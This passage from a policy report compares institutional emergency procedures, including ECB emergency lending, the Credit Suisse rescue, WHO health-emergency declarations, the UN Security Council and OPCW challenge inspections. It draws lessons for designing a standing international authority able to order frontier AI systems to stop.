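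The default rule lets emergency lending proceed when the Council is divided. The Council has 21 votes at any one time, so when all are in use, 14 members must object to stop a loan, and eight can protect it by refusing to object. If lending instead needed approval from two-thirds, eight opponents could block it. The default is easier for the other members to accept because the lending country carries the risk. A similar rule could let a stop order against an AI developer stand unless two-thirds of the members objected, though whether a state would accept this depends on the treaty and on what the state stands to lose.

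The default did little to protect Greece in 2015, when the country needed more money every week. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as normal collateral, and Greek banks turned to emergency loans from their national central bank. Depositors kept withdrawing cash, so the Bank of Greece repeatedly asked for a higher ceiling on these loans, and the ceiling reached almost €90 billion in June. Early on Saturday 27 June, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the terms offered by Greece's creditors. On Sunday the ECB's Governing Council left the ceiling unchanged, and on Monday the government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. The Council raised the ceiling by €900 million on 16 July, after Greece had agreed to negotiate a new rescue programme, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

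Critics accused the ECB of pressuring an elected government a week before a national vote. Its defenders replied that it could not allow unlimited lending to banks whose solvency depended on a government close to default. The ECB had faced similar criticism over Cyprus, and said in its *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014) that it neither provides nor approves emergency assistance and can only object to it. That describes the procedure accurately, but the Council can still set a date on which support will end, which gives it a great deal of influence over what a government does before then.

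### Credit Suisse and the cost of improvising

Switzerland had no suitable power ready when Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, began to fail in March 2023. A year earlier the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, had announced plans for a state guarantee of central bank loans to large banks in trouble, but the guarantee was not yet law. The council therefore relied on articles of the constitution that allow it to issue emergency ordinances.

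Cash's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* gives the sequence of events in the rescue of Credit Suisse. On 15 March the authorities declared that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the Swiss National Bank offered it support. The government issued an emergency ordinance on 16 March and amended it on 19 March, the Sunday it announced that UBS, a larger rival, would take over Credit Suisse. The ordinance also let the two banks merge without a shareholder vote, the kind of vote that had held up Barclays in 2008. Credit Suisse drew 168 billion francs in liquidity support by the end of the month and later repaid all of it.

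Improvisation was therefore about as fast as the American procedure, but it left the legal position uncertain for longer. On the same Sunday, the financial regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs, relying partly on a clause that the government had added to its ordinance that day. About 3,000 investors appealed. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) announced that the judges had revoked the order. They held that the bank had still been adequately capitalised, so the contractual condition for a write-off had not been met. They also found the new clause unconstitutional and the older banking laws that FINMA cited too vague to justify such an interference with property.

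FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling's effect in December 2025, according to Blick's *Credit Suisse* (2026). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026, when Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors’ Back-Pay Claims* reported that American arbitrators had also disagreed about whether a similar write-off trigger in former executives' deferred pay had been met. One reasoned that a bank's "capital adequacy" includes its ability to keep functioning under stress, while another reached the opposite result. The parties had agreed on a written trigger before the crisis, but they were still arguing over its meaning more than three years later.

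The government fared better in other cases. In October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed a Credit Suisse shareholder's claim for damages. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the court accepted, in written reasons published in September 2026, that the conditions for emergency law had existed. Its commentator thought the judgment left some questions about those powers open. The same month the court upheld cuts to the bonuses of former Credit Suisse managers. The government could base these cuts on article 10a of the Banking Act, which requires it to restrict pay at a large bank that receives state aid. A lower court had ruled that the article allowed only a delay in payment.

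The bonus and bond measures belonged to the same rescue but had different legal bases. The bonus measure relied on a specific provision that parliament had enacted for this situation, and the country's highest court has upheld it. The bond order relied on a clause that the government wrote on the day. One court has ruled against it, and the case is still under appeal. The comparison suggests that specific authority enacted in advance holds up better in court, but it does not prove this, because the appeal could change the outcome and the bond order took away far more money. The bonus provision also did not prevent litigation, and two courts read its central sentence differently.

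Parliament's control over the money was weak. According to Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral refuse de modifier les règles des crédits urgents*, a small finance delegation drawn from both chambers can approve urgent commitments at once, and the whole parliament votes later. Parliament refused its approval in April 2023, but the refusal had no legal effect. A parliamentary committee now wants any refusal to oblige the government to try to recover the money and withdraw from its commitments. The Federal Council opposes this, arguing that nobody would rely on a state guarantee that parliament might cancel a few weeks later, so the guarantee would no longer stop a panic.

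It may not always be wise to let a broad body undo what its standing authority does, because a guarantee works only if people believe it will last. But a later vote to reverse an order to stop a computer system would do much less harm, because the order works whether or not the developer expects members to lift it next month.

Switzerland has been slow to replace the improvised rules with permanent ones. Blick's *Le Conseil fédéral devra justifier tout recours au droit d'urgence* describes parliament's vote in September 2026 to make the government justify each emergency ordinance in a detailed report. The state guarantee of liquidity was still a proposal in October, when a committee of the upper chamber endorsed it, according to Keystone-ATS's *Le Public Liquidity Backstop clairement soutenu en commission*.

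### How much should the law settle beforehand?

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when elected politicians should hand power to officials who can't be voted out. He argues that a legislature should do so only if it can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable, the available tools are likely to work, and politicians would find it hard to keep to the goal themselves. He also argues that the officials should not make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

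Tucker then sets out how the legislature should design the delegation. The law should state the agency's purpose, the limits of its powers, who makes its decisions and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and disclose enough for the public to judge both its conduct and the arrangement itself. The law should also specify what happens in a crisis that the normal rules do not cover. If an agency reaches the limits of its powers, elected politicians should decide, by a procedure known in advance, whether to extend them.

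Lending to a solvent bank against good collateral passes these tests fairly well. Rescuing an insolvent firm fails them because someone must choose whose losses the public will cover, and Tucker insists that central banks leave that choice to elected governments. By this standard, the old section 13(3) gave the Federal Reserve too much freedom over AIG and Lehman, and the later requirement for Treasury approval was an improvement. The ECB's position in Greece fits his principles badly because its decision about liquidity became, in practice, part of a dispute over whether Greece would accept its creditors' terms.

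Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, goes further and wants Congress to define the triggers, scope and duration of financial emergency powers in detail. He complains that neither "unusual and exigent" nor "serious adverse effects" gives regulators a threshold to meet. He thinks such vagueness lets agencies act when they shouldn't, makes the next rescue hard for investors to predict, and gives Congress and the courts no standard for judging what happened.

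Menon is replying to Samer Saffarini, who would rely more on judges. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer need to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Saffarini argues that regulators who expect close review will be less inclined to claim false emergencies and will still be able to respond to real ones. Menon doubts that they will still be able to respond. He points out that judges usually rule after the crisis is over, and that officials who are unsure how a court will read a vague phrase may hesitate or choose a weaker but legally safer measure. The Swiss cases support him on timing, since the first ruling on the bonds came two and a half years after the write-off.

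Menon sees a better model in the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief. Its definition of a major disaster names hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural catastrophes, and the President must find that the damage is severe enough to warrant federal help. The Defense Production Act similarly requires the President to make four findings before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, including that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Menon suggests that Congress could list the financial events that count as unusual and exigent. He admits that regulators would then be unable to act in unlisted cases, but considers this an acceptable trade for certainty in the listed ones.

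The drawback may be greater than he allows. The emergencies of 2008, 2020 and 2023 began with mortgage debt, a virus and technology companies rushing to withdraw their deposits, and lawmakers who had just lived through one would probably not have listed the next. A phrase broad enough to cover all three, such as "a sudden loss of funding", would leave officials with nearly as much discretion as they have now. Even the Stafford Act leaves room for interpretation, since its list of catastrophes does not mention disease, yet President Trump declared major disasters in every state over Covid-19 in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, opposed further limits on section 13(3) because the central bank needed to respond "flexibly and nimbly".

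Menon's case is stronger for scope and duration than for triggers. Congress kept a vague trigger in 2010 but tightened the rules around it, and the Federal Reserve still acted within days in 2020 and 2023. Bernanke and former Treasury Secretaries Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner warned in *Firefighting* (2019) that the reform had removed tools that a future crisis might require. No company outside banking has failed on AIG's scale since the reform, so the ban on rescuing single firms has not been tested in a failure that large.

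### Information, money and willing borrowers

Central banks can act quickly partly because they, or supervisors who work closely with them, already inspect the banks that may need help. They see accounts that the public cannot, and their staff know whom to call outside business hours. This doesn't guarantee good judgment, and the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Still, they already knew which bank was in trouble and who ran it, while investigators in the AI cases of 2026 took days or weeks to establish comparable facts.

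A central bank can also carry out its decision itself. It credits the borrower's account with new money, without having to order any other institution to act. The borrower wants the loan and will hand over information and collateral to get it. The measures people challenged in the Swiss courts were mostly those that took something from them, such as bonds, bonuses or the value of their shares.

Stopping a frontier AI system would be closer to the write-off than to the loan, because the developer would usually prefer to continue and would control both the evidence and the machines. Even with a central bank's voting rules, a standing authority would lack a central bank's information and its means of acting alone. Members would have to supply these separately, and could start by requiring each developer to install and test a way to shut its systems down. American regulators drew a similar lesson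 from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and in July 2023 they urged banks to arrange their collateral and practise borrowing before they need the money.

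## How fast has the WHO declared global health emergencies, and what did that change?

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot inspect a country without its permission and has little money to hand out in a crisis, so its emergency power is quite different from a central bank's. One official, the Director-General, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm addressed to every government, without a vote by the WHO's more than 190 member states. Directors-General have declared nine such emergencies. Under the same basic procedure, one declaration came a week after the first notification and another almost a year after.

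### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

The World Health Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted the current rules, the International Health Regulations, in 2005, and they took effect in 2007. Such regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The Assembly normally meets once a year, in May. It elects the Director-General for a five-year term but cannot veto an emergency declaration.

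The procedure starts in the country where people fall ill. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If they conclude that the event may be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. They decide with the help of a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations, known as the decision instrument. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new type of human influenza go straight to notification. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

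- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. The threshold is low so that governments report events long before anyone knows whether they are emergencies. The WHO may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It then asks the government to verify them, and the government must send an initial reply within 24 hours.

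The Director-General normally then convenes an Emergency Committee of experts chosen for the event, at least one of whom should be a nominee of the affected country. The committee advises on whether the event meets the legal definition of a PHEIC, which is an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consider this advice, the scientific evidence and information from the affected country, but can decide against the committee.

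The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These expire after three months, but the Director-General can renew them. The regulations bar renewal beyond the second annual Assembly after the declaration, yet the WHO has kept renewing its recommendations on polio since 2014. The recommendations are by definition advice, so governments may ignore them. A government that goes further than the WHO advises and turns travellers away must explain why within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, but can't penalise it.

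### Nine declarations

The table counts from the day the WHO first heard of the event from a government or another source. For H1N1 influenza, that is the day the United States reported the new virus. Mexico had confirmed an unexplained outbreak of respiratory illness six days earlier.

| Emergency | First notification | Declaration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
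| Polio | None (long-running disease) | 5 May 2014 | Not applicable |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Zika and linked birth defects | October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 3 months |
| Ebola, eastern Congo (Kivu) | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days |
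| Mpox, new variant | No single date (detected September 2023) | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months from detection |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

The WHO declared no emergencies in 2025. The table also leaves out outbreaks that the WHO considered but never declared emergencies. A committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in Saudi Arabia, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending a declaration.

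Convening experts takes very little of this time. The WHO declared the H1N1 and Zika emergencies on the day the committee first met. The Ebola committee first met on 6 August 2014, after 136 of the 138 days had passed, and the declaration came two days later. In other cases the committee met early and advised waiting. The declaration came 30 days after the first meeting for mpox in 2022, and nine months after it for Ebola in Kivu.

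### H1N1 and the charge of overreaction

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC in April 2009, when only a handful of countries had found the new influenza virus and nobody knew how deadly it was. On 11 June she raised the WHO's separate influenza alert to its highest phase, which meant a pandemic was under way. Years earlier, some European governments had signed contracts that obliged them to buy vaccine once the alert reached that phase.

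The illness turned out to be mild for most people. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. The *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had also been paid by drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret to protect them from pressure, so outsiders could not check who was advising it.

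In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticised the secrecy, and the WHO now publishes the members' names. A later WHO-sponsored study estimated that the virus killed about as many people as seasonal influenza does, but that the victims were younger and so lost more years of life.

Part of the problem was that governments had signed contracts tying large purchases to the highest alert phase, as if it signaled a disaster. That phase depended on how widely the virus had spread and did not require it to be severe. The April declaration was defensible given what officials knew at the time, and the expensive consequences came from the contracts.

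### West African Ebola

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. Within days, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with staff in the area, called its spread unprecedented, and in June the charity said the outbreak was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency in August, well after it had the facts that the regulations require. By then, close to a thousand people had died in four countries.

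Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 explain some of the delay. Officials discussed a declaration in early June 2014, but worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delays unjustifiable. Two years of severe criticism over H1N1 may also have made the WHO cautious, although it is hard to show how much this influenced individual officials.

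The Ebola declaration helped move governments to act. In September the UN Security Council met on Ebola, the United Nations created a special mission, and the United States promised to send 3,000 troops. But an infected traveller had taken the virus to Nigeria in July, and two infected American aid workers had been flown home in early August, so some of this might have happened without a declaration. *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) suggests that international responses came faster when Americans were among the infected, but only as a hypothesis, because there were few emergencies to compare.

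Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of member states also imposed travel bans or similar measures that went beyond the WHO's advice. Infection Control Today's *WHO Committee Says Ebola Remains Public Health Emergency International Concern* reports that at a later meeting the committee still counted 34 countries with disproportionate restrictions that it found were hindering the response. The emergency lasted until March 2016, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

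### COVID-19: eight days and a lost month

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice by the city's health authorities. It asked the Chinese government for confirmation on 1 January and received it on 3 January. China did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly. Members who opposed a declaration cited the small number of cases abroad and the steps China was already taking. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could have declared an emergency anyway, but he accepted that it was too early. He then travelled to Beijing, reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on 30 January. By then, confirmed cases had risen in a week from about 580 to 7,818, across 19 countries.

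Member states asked for an independent review. Former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the panel, which published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* in 2021. The panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, about eight days before the WHO declared one.

The panel was harsher about what governments did afterwards, and called February 2020 "a lost month". A minority, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, began testing, tracing contacts and preparing hospitals. Most waited, and many took strong measures only after Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, or when their hospitals were filling up.

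Tedros's remark in March had no legal force, because the regulations did not then contain the word "pandemic". The WHO had issued the strongest alarm the law provided 41 days earlier. By the panel's account, the WHO delayed that alarm by about eight days, and many national governments then delayed their response for five times as long. A faster declaration would have given governments more warning, but it is doubtful how many would have acted on it.

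Several governments did act at once on travel. On 30 January the WHO advised against restricting it, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Governments are harder to fault for ignoring this advice than for ignoring the alarm. Some of the countries that did best in the first year, including New Zealand, relied on strict border controls, and the panel itself thought the regulations held back rapid action.

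### Mpox: a declaration without consensus

Britain told the WHO on 7 May 2022 that a traveller had mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and had rarely spread far outside Africa. Dozens of countries soon found cases, mostly among men who have sex with men. On 23 June the WHO's emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

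Tedros declared an emergency two days later. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's support. Opponents had argued that the disease was seldom fatal outside Africa, that it was largely confined to one group, and that a declaration might stigmatise that group. Supporters replied that the virus was spreading in a new way and that the legal criteria did not require the disease to be severe. The WHO published both sets of arguments, so outsiders could see why Tedros had chosen the minority view.

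It is unclear how much this declaration achieved. The United States declared its own emergency on 4 August, but cases in Europe had begun to fall by then, probably because people at risk had changed their behaviour and some had become immune. Rich countries used most of the vaccine. When Tedros declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, over a new variant centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that country had not received any vaccine for the public, and the first doses arrived three weeks later.

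### A declaration before the committee met

On 5 May 2026, the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri province, eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records that a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause on 15 May as Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. Tedros, the WHO's director-general, declared a global health emergency early on 17 May. At the time, Congo had eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital.

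Tedros pointed out in remarks published by WHO (2026) that no Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and relied on a paragraph of Article 12. The 2005 version of that paragraph already required the Director-General to ask the committee what to recommend if the Director-General and the affected country agreed that there was an emergency. His predecessors could perhaps have used it in the same way. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and he issued the temporary recommendations on 22 May.

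Declaring first saved only about two days. Identifying the disease took ten of the 12 days between the alert and the declaration. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) warns that GeneXpert, a widely used rapid-testing machine, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. The virus had also been circulating for some time before the alert, and no voting rule could have prevented that delay.

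The quick declaration did not bring the epidemic in Congo under control. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Tedros extended the emergency the next day. The Kivu epidemic of 2018–20, declared an emergency after 350 days, killed about 2,300 people. These death tolls don't show that the slower declaration was better, because doctors in Kivu had an effective vaccine and no vaccine is approved against Bundibugyo virus. Fighting had also driven more than 100,000 people in Ituri from their homes in the months before the Bundibugyo declaration. Uganda stopped its outbreak quickly. When the committee met again in August, the country had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

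Tedros could do little directly. By 20 May he had released $3.9 million from the WHO's contingency fund, far less than the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG. He also couldn't force governments to follow his advice. In its first statement, the WHO told countries not to close their borders, because closures would push travellers to unmonitored crossings. Newswav's *WHO* reported that Rwanda had already shut its border with eastern Congo, and that the United States was restricting entry by foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan.

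### Why officials hesitate

Missing information explains part of the delay in most of these cases. The WHO depends on governments to tell it what is happening, and a government may not know or may prefer not to say. Even an honest government has reason to hesitate, because other countries may respond with travel bans. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

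The same fear affects the people who decide whether to declare an emergency. During the Kivu outbreak, the committee advised against a declaration three times, beginning in October 2018, when Tedros accepted its advice (WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018)). In April 2019 it said that a declaration would bring no added benefit, a test that is not in the regulations. In June, after the disease had reached Uganda, members feared that border closures would damage Congo's economy. The committee supported a declaration only at its fourth meeting, three days after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport.

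An expert who cares about the affected country may reasonably oppose a declaration that would mainly cause trade bans and bring little help. But the committee's job was to judge whether there was an emergency. Because it also predicted how governments would misbehave, outsiders could no longer tell whether it had not declared an emergency because the risk was low or because it feared the consequences.

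The WHO also had only one level of alert, so a committee that was worried but uncertain had to choose between a global emergency and no alert at all. The members who met in January 2020 complained about this and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. Stocking's panel had suggested the same after Ebola. An intermediate level would let officials warn governments earlier and with less disruption, but governments that ignored the highest alert in February 2020 might well have given even less attention to a lower one.

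### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

After two years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly amended the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They include a committee of states to support implementation, a mechanism to coordinate funding, and a new level of alert called a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, coordinated action across whole governments and societies.

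The new level, "pandemic emergency", is above the existing alarm, the PHEIC, while the committees had asked for one below it. It may help in a situation like February 2020, when governments seemed to need the word "pandemic" before they acted. It does little to help officials decide whether to raise a first alarm on thin evidence. In May 2026 Tedros had to consider both levels, and decided that the Ebola epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

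The recommendations remain voluntary at either level. Even so, the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the amendments would let the WHO interfere with national decisions such as lockdowns. Italy and Israel were among the few other states to reject them. States that reject the amendments stay under the earlier text, so governments now work under different versions of the rules.

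The United States, which had been the WHO's largest funder, has also left the organisation. President Trump gave notice on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 among his reasons, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Members of an international body can punish the holder of an emergency power by leaving and withdrawing their funding, even if they have no vote to reverse its decisions. This form of control harms the remaining members and doesn't correct the decision that caused the complaint.

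### Heath on expertise and political choice

Critics accused the WHO of raising the alarm too readily in 2009 and waiting too long in 2014. Better scientists would not necessarily have satisfied either set of critics. In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), J. Benton Heath, then a lawyer at the US State Department, traces both failures to a mismatch between the WHO's expertise and the decisions it has to make. Heath argues that international bodies with emergency powers mostly base their authority on expertise, but managing a crisis requires political decisions. When experts make those decisions, the results can be "neither scientifically nor politically justifiable".

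A virologist can estimate how fast a disease is spreading, but deciding how many false alarms are worth one early warning, or whether to risk a poor country's trade to protect its neighbours, means choosing who should bear which risks. Governments normally handle questions that mix facts and values through hearings, consultation and debate, but Heath notes that these are often unavailable during a disaster.

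This matters especially for the WHO because it can't compel anyone. For Heath, an institution has authority when others defer to its decisions, and it claims authority by giving them a reason to defer, such as superior knowledge or a fair procedure. He thinks the WHO could not adequately justify its judgment that an emergency existed, the measures it recommended, or the influence of a small and insulated group of advisers. He wants the law to establish emergency bodies' authority and to make them answer to people whose interests they would otherwise disregard.

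Heath proposes three principles for designing such bodies. "Managed decentralization" would share decisions among several levels while keeping those decisions coordinated. "Epistemic openness" would keep the process open to knowledge and doubts from outside the official circle of experts. "Forced dissent" would make sure someone argues the opposing case even when time is short.

Events since Heath wrote offer some evidence on each of his proposals. The African Union's health agency declared a continental mpox emergency on 13 August 2024, a day before the WHO declared a global one, so a regional body can raise an alarm at least as fast. In 2022 the WHO decided to publish the arguments on both sides, which came close to what Heath wanted from dissent, and Tedros still acted within two days of the committee's meeting. By contrast, the committee on the Kivu Ebola outbreak agreed unanimously in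 April 2019 that a declaration would bring no benefit. A member assigned to argue the other side might have asked where the regulations made benefit a condition for declaring an emergency.

His principles are less relevant to what happened after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. Governments may defer more readily to a decision they regard as fair, but they still need laboratories, hospital beds and the will to close a border or leave it open. A standing authority for frontier AI would face the same difficulty if it had only the WHO's powers.

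## Why have states accepted fast procedures in some treaties and refused them in others?

The WHO can only advise governments, but the United Nations Security Council can give them binding orders. Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action", and provides that it acts on behalf of all UN members. In 1945, the UN's 51 founding states thus left urgent decisions to a body of 11. The UN now has 193 members and the Council has 15. Each Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters so that the Council can meet at any hour.

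Before it imposes sanctions or authorises force, the UN Security Council must itself determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a measure but will accept it usually abstains, which does not block it.

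### Three crises before the Security Council

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council met overnight and voted 14 to none that same day to demand Iraq's immediate withdrawal. Four days later it banned almost all trade with Iraq. No permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. Even the Soviet Union, which had armed it for years, was by then cooperating with the United States. The Council took much longer to authorise military action. On 29 November, 119 days after the invasion, it allowed member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. The UN had no army, so a coalition under American command fought the war.

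In Rwanda the Security Council failed although nobody cast a veto. When the genocide began on 7 April 1994, about 2,500 UN peacekeepers were already in the country. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers that day, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. Rwanda's government, which organised the killing, held an elected seat on the Council that year. On 17 May the Council reversed its decision and approved 5,500 troops, but governments were reluctant to supply them, and by late July only about 550 were there. By then the genocide had killed some 800,000 people. A later UN inquiry blamed a lack of political will and resources. A quicker voting procedure would not have helped much, because the Council took its first decision within two weeks, and that decision was to withdraw most of the force.

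The third case had a much less demanding text. On 23 March 2020 Secretary-General Guterres asked warring parties everywhere to stop fighting during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Council took 100 days to back him. Its members broadly supported a ceasefire, but China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO, and the United States, which accused the WHO of favouring China, refused. On 1 July the Council unanimously adopted a version that did not mention the WHO directly. Again nobody had cast a veto, because the sponsors held the draft back while they knew a permanent member would block it.

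A small, permanent body with binding powers took less than a day in one crisis and more than three months in another, under the same rules. It was fast when the powerful members agreed and the first step required little sacrifice from them.

### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, also has an emergency procedure. It created the procedure in the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, during the Korean War. If a veto prevents the Security Council from acting when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours of a request. The request can come from a majority of UN members or from any nine members of the Council, where no veto applies because the decision is procedural. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been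 a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The Assembly first met this way over the Suez crisis. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France, which were about to join the attack, vetoed action in the Council the next day. On 31 October the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which met on 1 November, demanded a ceasefire early on 2 November and set up the command of a new peacekeeping force on 5 November. The procedure was about as quick in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and vetoed a Council resolution the next day. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

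These votes weaken the second premise of the speed objection, that a broad body cannot decide within hours or days. A body of nearly 200 states voted within a week of an invasion because it already had a procedure in place. But the Assembly can only recommend, so whether states comply depends on other pressure. Britain and France stopped in 1956 largely because the United States threatened their finances, while Russia ignored the vote in 2022. The votes also don't show that a broad body could act in a crisis that lasts a few hours, or in one where the facts are secret or technical rather than visible to everyone, as an invasion is.

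### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses a default rule to avoid waiting for a vote. Under *Article IX*, any member that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, checks that the request is complete and starts to prepare a team. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, and it has no right to refuse them.

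The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. The Council may discuss the case for longer, but this must not delay the inspectors. It has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), a Washington research group, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can allow the inspection by not voting to stop it.

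This default, like the one for emergency lending in the euro area, favours action when members are divided. Governments chose the opposite default for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never taken effect. Its 51-member executive council must decide on a request for an on-site inspection within 96 hours of receiving it, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. An inspection is therefore blocked if 22 members abstain or stay away.

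### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In *The First Review Conference of the CWC* (2006), Mathews, who advised the Australian delegation during the negotiations, recalls that in 1992 some people who had worked on the treaty expected at least three or four requests a year.

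One explanation is that members had gentler options. A state can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from the suspected country, which must answer within ten days. Mathews reports that several states have resolved their concerns this way, and that the United States has preferred to raise suspicions bilaterally. The OPCW gives a related reason, noting that governments designed challenge inspections for a different political environment and in the past decade have instead asked it for ad hoc missions in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Such missions can be easier to arrange because the host often wants them.

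States avoid the procedure even when they make very serious accusations, and the availability of gentler options only partly explains why. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom requested a clarification from Russia, which replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). At the Executive Council's session that month, the British delegation accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" (*Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Britain could have requested an inspection under the same article as the clarification.

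The text of Article IX suggests why a state might hesitate to use its right to request an inspection. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion, which may come from spies. The Executive Council later reviews the inspectors' report, considers whether the accuser abused this right, and can discuss making it pay some of the cost. The suspected state may also have time to hide evidence, because the treaty's verification annex allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. It can also negotiate what they see there. If they find nothing, the suspected state can claim that the inspection cleared it.

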